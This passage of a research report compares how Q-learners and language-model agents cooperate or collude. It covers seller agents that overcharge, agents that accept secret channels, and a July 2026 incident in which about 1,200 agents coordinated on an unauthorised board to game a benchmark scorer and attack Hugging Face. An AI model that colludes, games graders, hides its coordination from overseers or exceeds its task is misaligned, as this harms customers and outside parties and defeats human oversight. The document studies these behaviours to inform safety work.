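| 40 | 0.95 | 5% | 55% | 85% | 83% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 3% | 60% | 91% | 88% |

With the standard amount of exploration, people cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. It was largest, at 59 percentage points, when R was 40 and δ was 0.75. The Q-learners almost never cooperated in that game, even though grim trigger is risk-dominant there. Risk dominance helps to predict when Q-learners will cooperate more, but they seem to need a much larger margin of safety than people do. With more exploration, the Q-learners cooperated even less in the risky games but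 slightly more than people in the two safest.

Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people do better than Q-learners in risky games because people can infer one another's intentions and have practised cooperation all their lives, while a Q-learner starts with no experience. In the original comparison, people changed partners after each game but the Q-learners kept theirs. Rematching the Q-learners within groups of ten made the comparison fairer and widened the gap, with cooperation among them staying below 10% except when δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40.

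The programs also did not always reach an equilibrium. In the safest game, 64% of them learned a strategy of cooperating only after both players had defected in the previous round. Two programs using this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, even though either could gain by defecting in a round when the other cooperates. The strategy disappeared in the groups of ten.

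In an earlier version of the 2026 paper, also titled *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) had already found that algorithms cooperate less than people when cooperation is very risky or when no equilibrium supports it. They also tested ChatGPT, using the now outdated GPT-3.5. Its cooperation hardly depended on the reward or the discount factor, so results about Q-learners may not carry over to language models.

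### The same pull in a market and on a lake

Kasberger and colleagues note that their prisoner's dilemma can also describe a market with two possible prices. If the players in the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75 are sellers, customers pay the low price in nearly every round. If they are fishing fleets, the lake runs out of fish. The incentive to settle on the safe outcome comes from the players' own payoffs, so it is equally strong in both cases. It protects the customers at no cost to them, but it hurts the fleets and the villages around the lake.

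The protection can disappear quickly. In the same game, raising δ to 0.95 increased the Q-learners' cooperation from almost nothing to 55%, or to 85% with more exploration. Sellers may well have the higher δ, because their next round comes sooner. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a fleet that sets its catch once a year has a δ of about 0.95, while a shop that changes its prices every hour has one above 0.99999. A program would use such a value only if its designer chose it.

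Sellers can also test a rival's intentions at less risk than fishing fleets can. An online shop can see its rival's price, and it can withdraw a price rise within the hour if the rival doesn't follow. A fleet that stays in port for a season cannot get the season back, and may never learn what its neighbour caught. Palmer and colleagues built a version of the climbing game in which two simulated firefighters each make a choice that they cannot take back. Agents using two existing learning methods mostly found the better outcomes when they could see each other while choosing, but settled on worse ones when they could not.

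This difference suggests that the risk of cooperating alone may deter online sellers less than fishing fleets, though nobody seems to have tested the difference directly. If so, equilibrium selection hinders some beneficial cooperation more than it hinders collusion.

### Which remedies could a cartel use too?

Conventions are the simplest remedy. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to make agents' choices consistent. A social convention, such as a traffic rule, sets which joint action to prefer when choices conflict. Role assignment limits the actions open to each agent. In a software team, for example, one agent might write the code and another test it. In a common-interest game, agents follow a convention willingly once they expect the others to. The hunters in the stag hunt need only be more than three-quarters confident of each other's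 cooperation.

A designer can build a convention into every agent and publish it, which a cartel can't do. But sellers may not need to publish anything, because any number they all see, such as a manufacturer's recommended price, could serve as their convention. Conventions are probably the remedy a cartel could most easily obtain without leaving evidence.

Communication, which Claus and Boutilier also mention, works best when nobody has a reason to lie. A hunter that plans to hunt hares earns 3 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by promising to hunt the stag. A seller that plans to undercut gains from a false promise, because undercutting earns more if the rival keeps its price high. The fleets have the same reason to distrust each other's promises, but they can negotiate in public, with observers who can check the catch, while sellers who discuss prices risk prosecution and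 may leave a record.

A source outside the group can recommend an action to each agent, and each does best to follow the recommendation if the others do. A traffic light works this way. A fisheries authority can announce a quota for each fleet, and a coordinating program can assign tasks to a team of software agents. A cartel could get its recommendations from a shared supplier of pricing software, which might present them as ordinary business advice, though investigators could at least demand the supplier's records.

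Shared training doesn't by itself ensure that agents will coordinate. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a team as one decision-maker identifies the best total payoff, but doesn't determine which of several equally good joint actions each agent will choose when it acts alone. If a developer trains two teams separately and then mixes their members, the agents can still clash. The developer therefore has to give all its agents the same solution. Competing sellers could most easily get shared training through a common supplier, which would have to do the same for a cartel.

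A designer can also reduce the loss from cooperating alone. Claus and Boutilier found in a related game that programs reached the best outcome more often when the penalty for a failed attempt was smaller. In the stag hunt, suppose a fund raises the payoff for hunting the stag alone from 0 to 2.5. Hunting the stag then earns 3.25 on average against a partner who is equally likely to hunt the stag or hares, compared with 3 for hunting hares, so the better outcome also becomes the risk-dominant one. The fund pays nothing if both hunters pursue the stag.

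A public body could offer fleets similar insurance if it can verify who limited their catch. Raising a lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to 1 would lower the fleets' threshold for risk dominance from 0.6 to 0.5, although overfishing would still be tempting. Sellers could also insure each other, but payments between competitors are harder to hide than a shared reference price.

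## Do language model agents meet the same obstacles?

A manufacturer's recommended price can coordinate two sellers only if both take it into account. A Q-learning program starts with no information about recommended prices and would have to learn by trial and error to follow one. A language model can already interpret one, because it is a neural network trained to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, including accounts of price wars, cartels and fishing quotas. It is then trained further to follow instructions. Companies now build many of their AI agents on such models.

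### What earlier training changes

Earlier training weakens the exploration obstacle most. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices alone in a simulated market, without telling it how many customers would buy at each price. Within 100 rounds, it was charging close to the best price in all three runs. The Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues, which also faced a rival, took about 850,000 rounds to settle. GPT-4 relied on notes that it wrote for itself to read in the next round. All 12 runs settled on the best price when the economists kept these notes, but only 6 of 12 did when the notes were erased after every round.

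A language model's weights, the numbers set by its training, usually stay fixed while the agent plays. The agent's behaviour still changes in response to earlier moves, but the rule that turns those moves into the next action stays the same. This reduces nonstationarity but doesn't remove it, because each agent still has to work out from a few moves how the other behaves, and a company can replace the model behind its agent overnight.

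Copies of one model also share expectations, which helps with equilibrium selection. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out. Suppose there are ten equally good places to meet. Two agents choosing at random will meet 10% of the time. Two copies that each pick the same favourite place 90% of the time will meet about 81% of the time, even if neither knows the other is a copy.

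According to *More than Independent* (2026), copies of one model match each other's answers much more often than pairs of people manage to, although agreement is weaker on harder targets and with unfamiliar partners. The paper also describes how a convention can grow. Copies that share an empty wiki find each other's notes only if they pick the same page title. Once a page had notes, a copy that had read it was more likely to add its own, and this likelihood rose with the number of notes.

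None of these three changes depends on who gets hurt, so they should help a cartel as much as a fishing agreement. But the same training also exposed the models to ideas about fairness, law and harm, which may lead them to treat the two cases differently. It is therefore important to distinguish what an agent can do when it tries (capability) from how readily it does so unprompted (propensity).

### Language models that set prices

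In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. Before setting a price, each agent read its own notes, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them that their rival was a program. The prompt instructed them to make long-run profit their top priority and did not mention collusion.

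The economists tried two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each. In one, they repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that a seller with a lower price than its competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits came close to those of a monopolist. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain (0 for competition, 1 for monopoly) was about 0.55.

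In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the prompt. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92, and the profit gain was about 0.43. GPT-5.2 still overcharged customers, but less successfully than GPT-4 had.

The agents' notes partly explain the overcharging. Of 88,419 sentences of plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To find out whether such sentences affected prices, the economists rewound the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars, and erased its other notes. On average, the agent then charged more than in the original run, by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Plans to undercut the rival lowered the price by about the same amount. So the plans affect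 the price, but warnings about price wars are too rare to explain most of the overcharging by themselves.

The agents also retaliated, but only mildly. With the first prompt, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, a seller cut its own by about one cent in the next round, and the effect then faded over several rounds. That is probably too little to deter price cuts. In this market, a seller that drops from 1.80 to 1.60 for one round earns about 0.037 more in that round, while retaliation at the estimated rate would reduce its later profit by only about 0.021. The agents' expectation of a price war, which the models learned before entering the market, may therefore do more to keep prices high than the retaliation itself.

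In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether such high prices survive when the sellers differ. They used the same market with a smaller open model from DeepSeek, which has 32 billion weights. In the prompt, they gave each agent a discount factor and told it to maximise its discounted profit. They ran each combination of sellers ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

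| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that ignores the future (δ = 0) | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
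| A patient agent and a Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

These percentages look small because the monopoly price is only 31% above the competitive one. If both sellers charge 1.80, their profit gain is about 0.9, slightly more than Calvano's Q-learners achieved. At 1.58, the gain is still more than a third. Unequal information weakened the collusion considerably, but customers would still have noticed it.

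Coordination failed even when a language model was paired with a Q-learner that had stopped learning. That Q-learner's strategy was fixed, so nonstationarity can't explain the failure. More likely, the obstacle was that the two agents had no shared expectations. The language model held its price steady as an invitation to cooperate, but the Q-learner had learned its strategy with another Q-learner and kept jumping between prices. The pair of language models of different sizes fits this explanation too. It took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, but the smaller model eventually followed the larger one's price.

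Keppo and colleagues also added sellers, and report that collusion weakened with four and did not emerge with five. But they compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price would normally fall as sellers are added. The next table instead uses the competitive and monopoly prices that their demand formula implies for each number of sellers.

| Patient sellers | Price the agents charged | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
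|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 |

Three agents charged the full monopoly price. With five agents, the lowest price in the last round was on average still 15% above what competition among five would produce. Coordination got harder as the group grew, as it does for people and for simpler learners, but five sellers did not reach competitive prices within 1,000 rounds.

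The same researchers then tried GPT-5-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI. Two patient agents charged 2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. This is worse for customers than the smaller model's price, but it barely helps the sellers, because so many customers leave that each seller earns about 0.24 per round, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly. Unequal information lowered the price only to 2.09, so the fragility in the first table may depend on the model. A simple instruction to avoid collusion brought the price for two patient agents down to 1.04, barely above cost and well below the competitive price. GPT-5-mini seems to have followed a general idea of what cooperative or competitive sellers do, without working out which price would earn the most.

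### Secret channels and unfair advantages

Sellers are rivals from the start, but agents on the same team can also turn against the team's goal. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of agents a joint task, such as dividing up software tickets or arranging transfers of hospital patients. The agents discussed their plans on a shared channel, then each made its own choices. In the main test, two of them could also talk on a secret channel, but nobody told them to use it against the others.

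The researchers tested nineteen models for collusion. They calculated from the agents' choices whether the pair had gained an advantage, and they had another language model judge the messages. They conclude that most of the models tend to collude when given a secret channel.

This may overstate the problem. In the researchers' example of an unprompted secret message, an agent claims a high-priority job that suits its skills and suggests that it and the recipient avoid duplicating work. This is ordinary teamwork, except that the other agents can't read the message. When the researchers instead told a pair of agents to pursue their own shared goal, one proposed leaving the heavy work to the rest of the team.

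The formal definition has a similar weakness. Under it, a group colludes if its choices lower the team's result by at least some amount Δ compared with normal operation. If a team normally scores 100 and Δ is 5, two agents whose choices reduce the score to 94 count as colluding, whether they schemed or misunderstood each other. It therefore helps to read the agents' messages as well as the scores. But messages alone can also be misleading, because agents often planned to collude and then chose actions that did no harm, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

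Zeng and Rudzicz tested propensity more directly by asking agents whether they wanted an unfair advantage. Four agents competed for points in a bluffing card game and in a game about harvesting apples beside a polluted river. The researchers offered one agent either a secret channel to a partner or secret strategic hints for both, and said openly that this was unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty.

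Ten of the twelve models in the main test accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every time. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Unlike Qwen, Claude also turned down tools that were openly available to everybody, so its refusals are hard to interpret as a defence of fairness.

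The instruction to win explains some of the acceptances. Without it, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate for the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the secret channel. The eight open-weight models behaved the same with or without the instruction.

Models that were willing to collude did not always form an alliance, because the chosen partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always offered to share the hints with Claude, which refused, so only 3% and 5% of their attempts succeeded. Both probably could have colluded with a different partner. An attempt by two agents to share a lake can also fail because one of them refuses.

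Agents also collude when they are simply allowed to talk. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, reports that cartels formed spontaneously in eight-round auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models. The prompts explained how to send messages and said that an agent could stay silent.

### Cooperation that people want

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of beneficial cooperation. It used a language model to turn entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the payoffs of a standard two-player game. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons or build them faster, while a rival state makes the same choice. Fifteen models, all released by the end of 2025, each played both sides, making one decision per side without communication. The table gives the percentage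 of cases in which they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Matching one of two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 88% |
| Average of all fifteen | 47% | 57% | 80% |

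Across all the games, the models reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. They did fairly well when they only had to make the same choice, and much worse when cooperating alone was risky. A model's results in the prisoner's dilemma did not predict its results in the stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash usually defected when defecting paid, but cooperated very well when both players had a common interest. GPT-5.2 was better at cooperating when defecting paid than when it had to rely on a copy of itself to cooperate too.

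The matching game shows that shared expectations help models coordinate but can be disrupted. When the payoffs were stated, copies of the same model agreed 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Some of this agreement came from picking the first option listed, and shuffling the order for each player lowered the rate by 10.5 percentage points. Pairs of different models also did worse than pairs of copies, by an average of 6 points across the games, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

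The stories strongly affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best outcome less often in games where their interests conflicted. When given only the numbers, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A model that treats an arms race as dangerous in a story may treat the same payoffs in a table as a textbook problem with a standard answer.

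Outside help worked well, as it does for simpler learners. Cobben and colleagues told six models that a trusted mediator would privately recommend an action to each player, which raised the rate of best outcomes by 31 points. Promises were less reliable. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve, crashes rose from 6% to 26% after an exchange of messages and to 38% with a binding contract. When a model learned that the other driver would swerve, it often drove straight, and sometimes both did.

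These games lasted one round. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network for many rounds. A player earned 7 from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for defecting on a neighbour who cooperated, and nothing otherwise.

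The researchers tested nine open-weight models on a grid of 625 agents, each with four neighbours. Cooperation varied so much between models that no single one can represent language models as a whole. They then chose the model that matched people best, a version of Meta's Llama 4. Its agents cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people. This similarity is not very surprising, since the researchers picked the model for its fit.

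People varied more than the agents in how often they cooperated. Some people cooperated most of the time and others hardly ever, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the agents. A group of copies is therefore more predictable than a group of people, which should help its members coordinate. But it may also have fewer members who keep cooperating when others defect and could draw the group out of mutual defection.

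Experiments with shared resources most closely resemble the case of the fishing fleets, and their results are discouraging. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups of language model agents failed to preserve a shared renewable resource in GovSim, a 2024 simulation. The paper also cites experiments on shared costs in which models that reasoned better did not reliably cooperate more. Exploration is very unlikely to be the obstacle here, since the models' training data almost certainly includes many accounts of what happens to an overused lake.

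### The same bids under two names

The most successful cooperation between language models might be collusion. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Google's Gemini bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives capacity in proportion to it. In the basic example, two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. If both bid 0.5, which is the Nash equilibrium, each gets half, worth 1, and gains 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9.

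In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the agents learned to bid low and approached the best joint outcome, but they did so with a prompt that included an explanation that everybody gains if all the bids fall together, and advice to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. When the prompt gave only the goal of the highest total payoff over all the rounds, the agents changed their bids very slowly and the result depended on where the bids started. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the agents can coordinate, but weak evidence that they tend to do so without such advice.

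They call the result cooperation, which it is for the bidders, but the network's operator receives 0.2 instead of 1. Fish and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued equally. When told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents bid well below the item's value, and each kept 11.5% of that value per round on average. When told instead that higher bids win more often, they kept only 0.6%. Fish and colleagues describe the low bids as collusion at the auctioneer's expense.

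The second game that Yao and colleagues used has the same ambiguity. Two agents each choose a quantity *x*, and each earns *x* × (15 − the total quantity). At the Nash equilibrium both choose 5 and earn 25, while at the joint optimum both choose 3.75 and earn about 28. The payoffs could equally describe two fleets that catch less per trip as the total catch rises or two producers that hold back supply to raise the price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language models divided up the market in a related game with several products, and it presents this as evidence of collusion.

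One of the Gemini agents cut its quantity first, the other followed, and both reached 3.75 by the fifth round. The researchers then made the second agent's quantity jump to 5.625. The first agent responded with 5 and returned to 3.75 once the other had cut back. Q-learners need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this kind of brief, forgiving punishment. The agents became more selfish as the last round approached, because they had little future cooperation left to lose.

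### Comparing the obstacles

In the repeated games, exploration is a much smaller obstacle to both harmful and beneficial coordination for language models than for Q-learners. Sellers settled on high prices within a few hundred rounds, and prompted agents in the quantity game found their joint optimum within five rounds. However, agents that knew the rules but had no strategy in their prompt were cautious and explored little, so they could stay at a poor outcome just because they started there.

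Nonstationarity also matters less, at least between copies of one model. The sellers and the agents in the quantity game recovered quickly from changes in each other's behaviour. But no experiment here let a company replace its model mid-game, which is the kind of change real agents will face most often.

Most of the remaining difficulty is in equilibrium selection, which depends heavily on what the agents can see. In Keppo and colleagues' market, a seller that could not see its rival's past prices kept its own price steady and did not respond to the rival's attempts to raise the price. With more than two players, Yao and colleagues' agents cooperated if they saw every individual choice, but behaved erratically if they saw only the total. An agent can calculate its own payoff from the total, but it cannot tell who is cooperating. Online prices are usually easier to observe than fishing catches,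 so this obstacle too may do less to prevent sellers from colluding than to prevent fishers from conserving a lake's fish.

The experiments differ too much to show that language models collude more readily than they cooperate, even though the sellers overcharged without being told to and many models failed to cooperate in an arms race. The sellers met for hundreds of rounds, so a rival could respond to a price cut, while the models in GT-HarmBench made one decision and had no reason to fear retaliation. A purely self-interested player never cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma played once, so a cooperation rate of 47% is rather high.

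Any asymmetry is more likely to lie in the models' propensity than in their ability. Some models refuse an advantage when it is obviously unfair, and an instruction to avoid collusion can lower prices dramatically. Neither fact shows that the models are worse at collusion, because the refusals depend on a description that a colluding company is unlikely to provide, and the instruction works only if somebody includes it. Asking a model what it would do is not enough either. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it said that it would not.

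### The missing experiment

None of these experiments keeps the players' payoffs fixed and changes only what happens to outsiders. Zeng and Rudzicz come close, but they changed how they described the harm rather than who suffered it. In Backmann and colleagues' stories, cooperation was never the harmful choice. Johnsen and Kvaløy made nearly the right comparison, but with students instead of language models.

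A matched experiment could use two companies that each operate a dam. In every round, each company either holds back water, which is the cooperative move, or releases it, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report. In one version, each company that holds back water leaves households downstream short of it. In another, holding back water protects the same households from flooding. In a third, nobody lives downstream. The three prompts would differ in only one sentence, and the effects on households would never change the companies' payoffs.

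Each version would need two sets of instructions. Asking the agents to earn as much as possible together would measure capability, and asking each to maximise its own long-run profit would measure propensity. If the agents managed to hold back water equally often in both versions under the first instruction, but did so less often under the second in the version where households went short, their training would have given them an asymmetry that simple learners lack. If the rates in the two versions matched under both instructions, the symmetry argument would also apply to language models.

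The researchers should also state the harm in plain numbers in some runs and in moral terms in others, because wording alone changed the answers so much in Zeng and Rudzicz's tests. They should pair copies of one model as well as different models, since one reluctant partner might be enough to prevent collusion. The experiment would need nearly 400 independent pairs for each version to reliably detect a fall in cooperation from 50% to 40%. The pricing experiments used 5 to 21 runs per condition, which was enough only because the differences were so big.

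### Do simple games predict what agents will do?

Even a perfect comparison would use a simple game, and there are good reasons to doubt that such games predict how agents behave at work. The same model can cooperate in a story and defect when it sees only the payoffs, so its choices in an abstract game may be better evidence of how it handles exercises than of how it would handle an arms race. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also found that their agents cooperated roughly as much as people on average but followed different rules for responding to their neighbours. A group of agents could therefore behave like people in one setting and quite differently in another.

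Models may also act differently if they realise they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues checked the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this and found them in only about 0.3% of cases. This is reassuring, although a model may not write down everything that influences it.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports a link between how models cooperate in games and how well they work as a team on scientific tasks. Such a link makes sense when the task resembles the game, for instance when an agent can benefit from its teammates' work without contributing. It is less clear that a model's behaviour in a two-player dilemma would predict what it does when it can communicate secretly and works unsupervised for a week.

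Field data can't settle the matter yet. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, but those companies may differ from their competitors in many other ways, and probably few of them used language models. Incidents such as the one in July 2026 involve agents doing real work, but have no control group.

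## What did 1,200 agents coordinating without permission show?

The July 2026 incident began when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well AI models can break into software. OpenAI intended each agent to work on its task alone, but some noticed the others, and between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack harmed an outsider, so this was collusion even though the agents made little effort to hide from people.

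Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had the right to redact anything that was not already public. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some decisions about the text partly by considering whether companies would invite outsiders in again.

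The bigger problem is that three people could not read that much material, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents' summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group was. The message counts are probably more reliable than the explanations of why agents did things.

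### A common aim

Each ExploitGym task requires the agent to use one particular flaw in a program, and in some tasks that flaw turns out to be useless. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. All the agents stuck on them wanted a way to make the automated scorer accept a false solution. A trick that worked for one would probably work for all, and one agent's success did not reduce the others' chances.

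The situation was closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because the agents had nothing to gain from letting each other down. The worst an agent could do was free-ride, using the others' discoveries and contributing none, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents doing this. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, which also fits a common interest. So the incident is good evidence about agents that already share an unwanted goal, but not about whether rivals could keep a cartel together.

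### One discovery served everybody

Two Q-learning sellers have to find the high price by chance at the same time, but an agent on the board could try something alone and tell the rest. Suppose each of 500 agents has a 1% chance of finding a useful trick in a day. If they work separately, about five of them will have it by the evening. If they share what they find, there is a 99% chance that all 500 will. A larger group therefore helps agents that share their discoveries, even though it makes random exploration more disruptive for simple learners.

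Within an hour of the board's creation, one agent suggested a general way to find the correct answer to any task without solving it. Another agent later confirmed that it worked. On 11 July, an agent found a serious weakness in Hugging Face's systems, a second agent reproduced the finding and posted it, and the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

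The group could also learn things that no single agent could. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees what the scorer does next. Before submitting, some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others afterwards. Most of these attempts failed, but a few gave the group a little of that information.

Mistakes spread just as easily. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, the agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents had worked out answers within hours and could have passed by submitting them. Instead, they spent days trying to get around the imagined check, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. By 13 July, they had not found a general way to get around it. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and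 how much distracted them.

### Choosing a meeting place and a leader

The agent that started the main board did not know that another had already existed for about five hours. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on the new board, and it soon overtook the old one. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that the earlier board "just happened not to take off as much". A board becomes more useful as more agents join it, so a small lead tends to grow, as it did in Claus and Boutilier's matching game.

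The agents' similarity must have helped them coordinate. About 95% were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood messages that seem far too short to make sense, possibly because they were similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes a few hours apart. Nobody wrote to the first mailbox, but other agents copied the second, and the idea spread.

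One agent became a leader without being appointed. It arrived about ten hours after the board started, with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and it began assigning work, partly because it saw "too many duplicate efforts". While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other coordinators became more important once the attack began.

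The agents also developed a common vocabulary for managing shared resources. They used HOLD and STOP to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, and "owner" for the agent responsible for a particular resource. When an important file disappeared and its owner stopped replying, a teammate announced a countdown and replaced the file after nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. Another agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher about access to some data, but dropped the idea when a second agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person.

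These conventions worked only when agents read the messages in time and chose to respect them, so getting hundreds of agents to follow a convention was harder than settling on one. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Another reacted furiously when its work was overwritten despite a HOLD. A third accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted.

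Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. But this figure covers only agents that were already cooperating without permission. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, and many of them could presumably solve their tasks.

Agents often noted that the attack went beyond their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but very few held back. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part at all. Between three and six considered alerting a person or reporting the activity outside the group, but none did. However, the models were running without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce their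 tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

### Partners that come and go

The board's membership kept changing, because agents stopped when they finished their tasks or ran out of budget. A newcomer could read what others had discovered, see which jobs were open and start work. During the attack, many newcomers did so almost immediately. The founder's notes also let its successor continue the same project with a fresh budget. Calvano and colleagues' sellers, by contrast, had to learn again when they met new rivals.

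Coordination even survived the loss of an earlier message board. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system agents had been using to leave each other messages, erasing everything on it. By 8 July, agents in the next round of tests had found new ways to communicate.

Losing many members at once seems to have done more damage. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. All the main coordinators of the attack were gone by then or soon afterwards, and activity fell sharply. However, the attack had also produced nothing useful about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue.

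New agents constantly replaced old ones, while the underlying models stayed the same. The incident therefore shows that copies of a model can replace one another smoothly, but not how well a group would cope if half its members suddenly ran on an unfamiliar model from another company.

### Risking one's own task

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make its task impossible. The leading coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers for them, preferably ones with little budget left. Recruiters could be pushy, and one told a reluctant agent that it had nothing to lose and that the information would save hundreds of others. Several volunteers ended their own runs by carrying out these experiments.

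Many of these sacrifices were smaller than they sound. An agent that had already seen the answer to its task usually believed that the scorer would disqualify it. One such agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up, but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still expected to pass, removed an experiment it had set up minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk too high for the small benefit.

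Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer, however small the risk. In this respect the experiments were a dilemma inside the larger stag hunt, and the fact that some agents cooperated anyway needs an explanation.

### Did training for teamwork cause it?

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams. In authorised use, an agent can launch several helpers, divide a job among them and exchange information with them through an official tool. Wijk and colleagues report that one researcher said this training could explain why agents acted on requests from the board, but their investigation did not cover this question.

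OpenAI, which could examine its own training records, found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training, even when the official tool was switched off. OpenAI believes the agents began doing this because they generalised from their training with the tool, and that further training reinforced it. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

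A forum essay, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, argues that nobody should have been surprised, because developers reward agents for coordinating on coding projects too large for any one of them, which teaches the agents to put the group first. Wanted and unwanted teamwork have much the same structure, so it is hard to teach one without the other. This extends the symmetry argument to how training affects a model's behavior in new situations.

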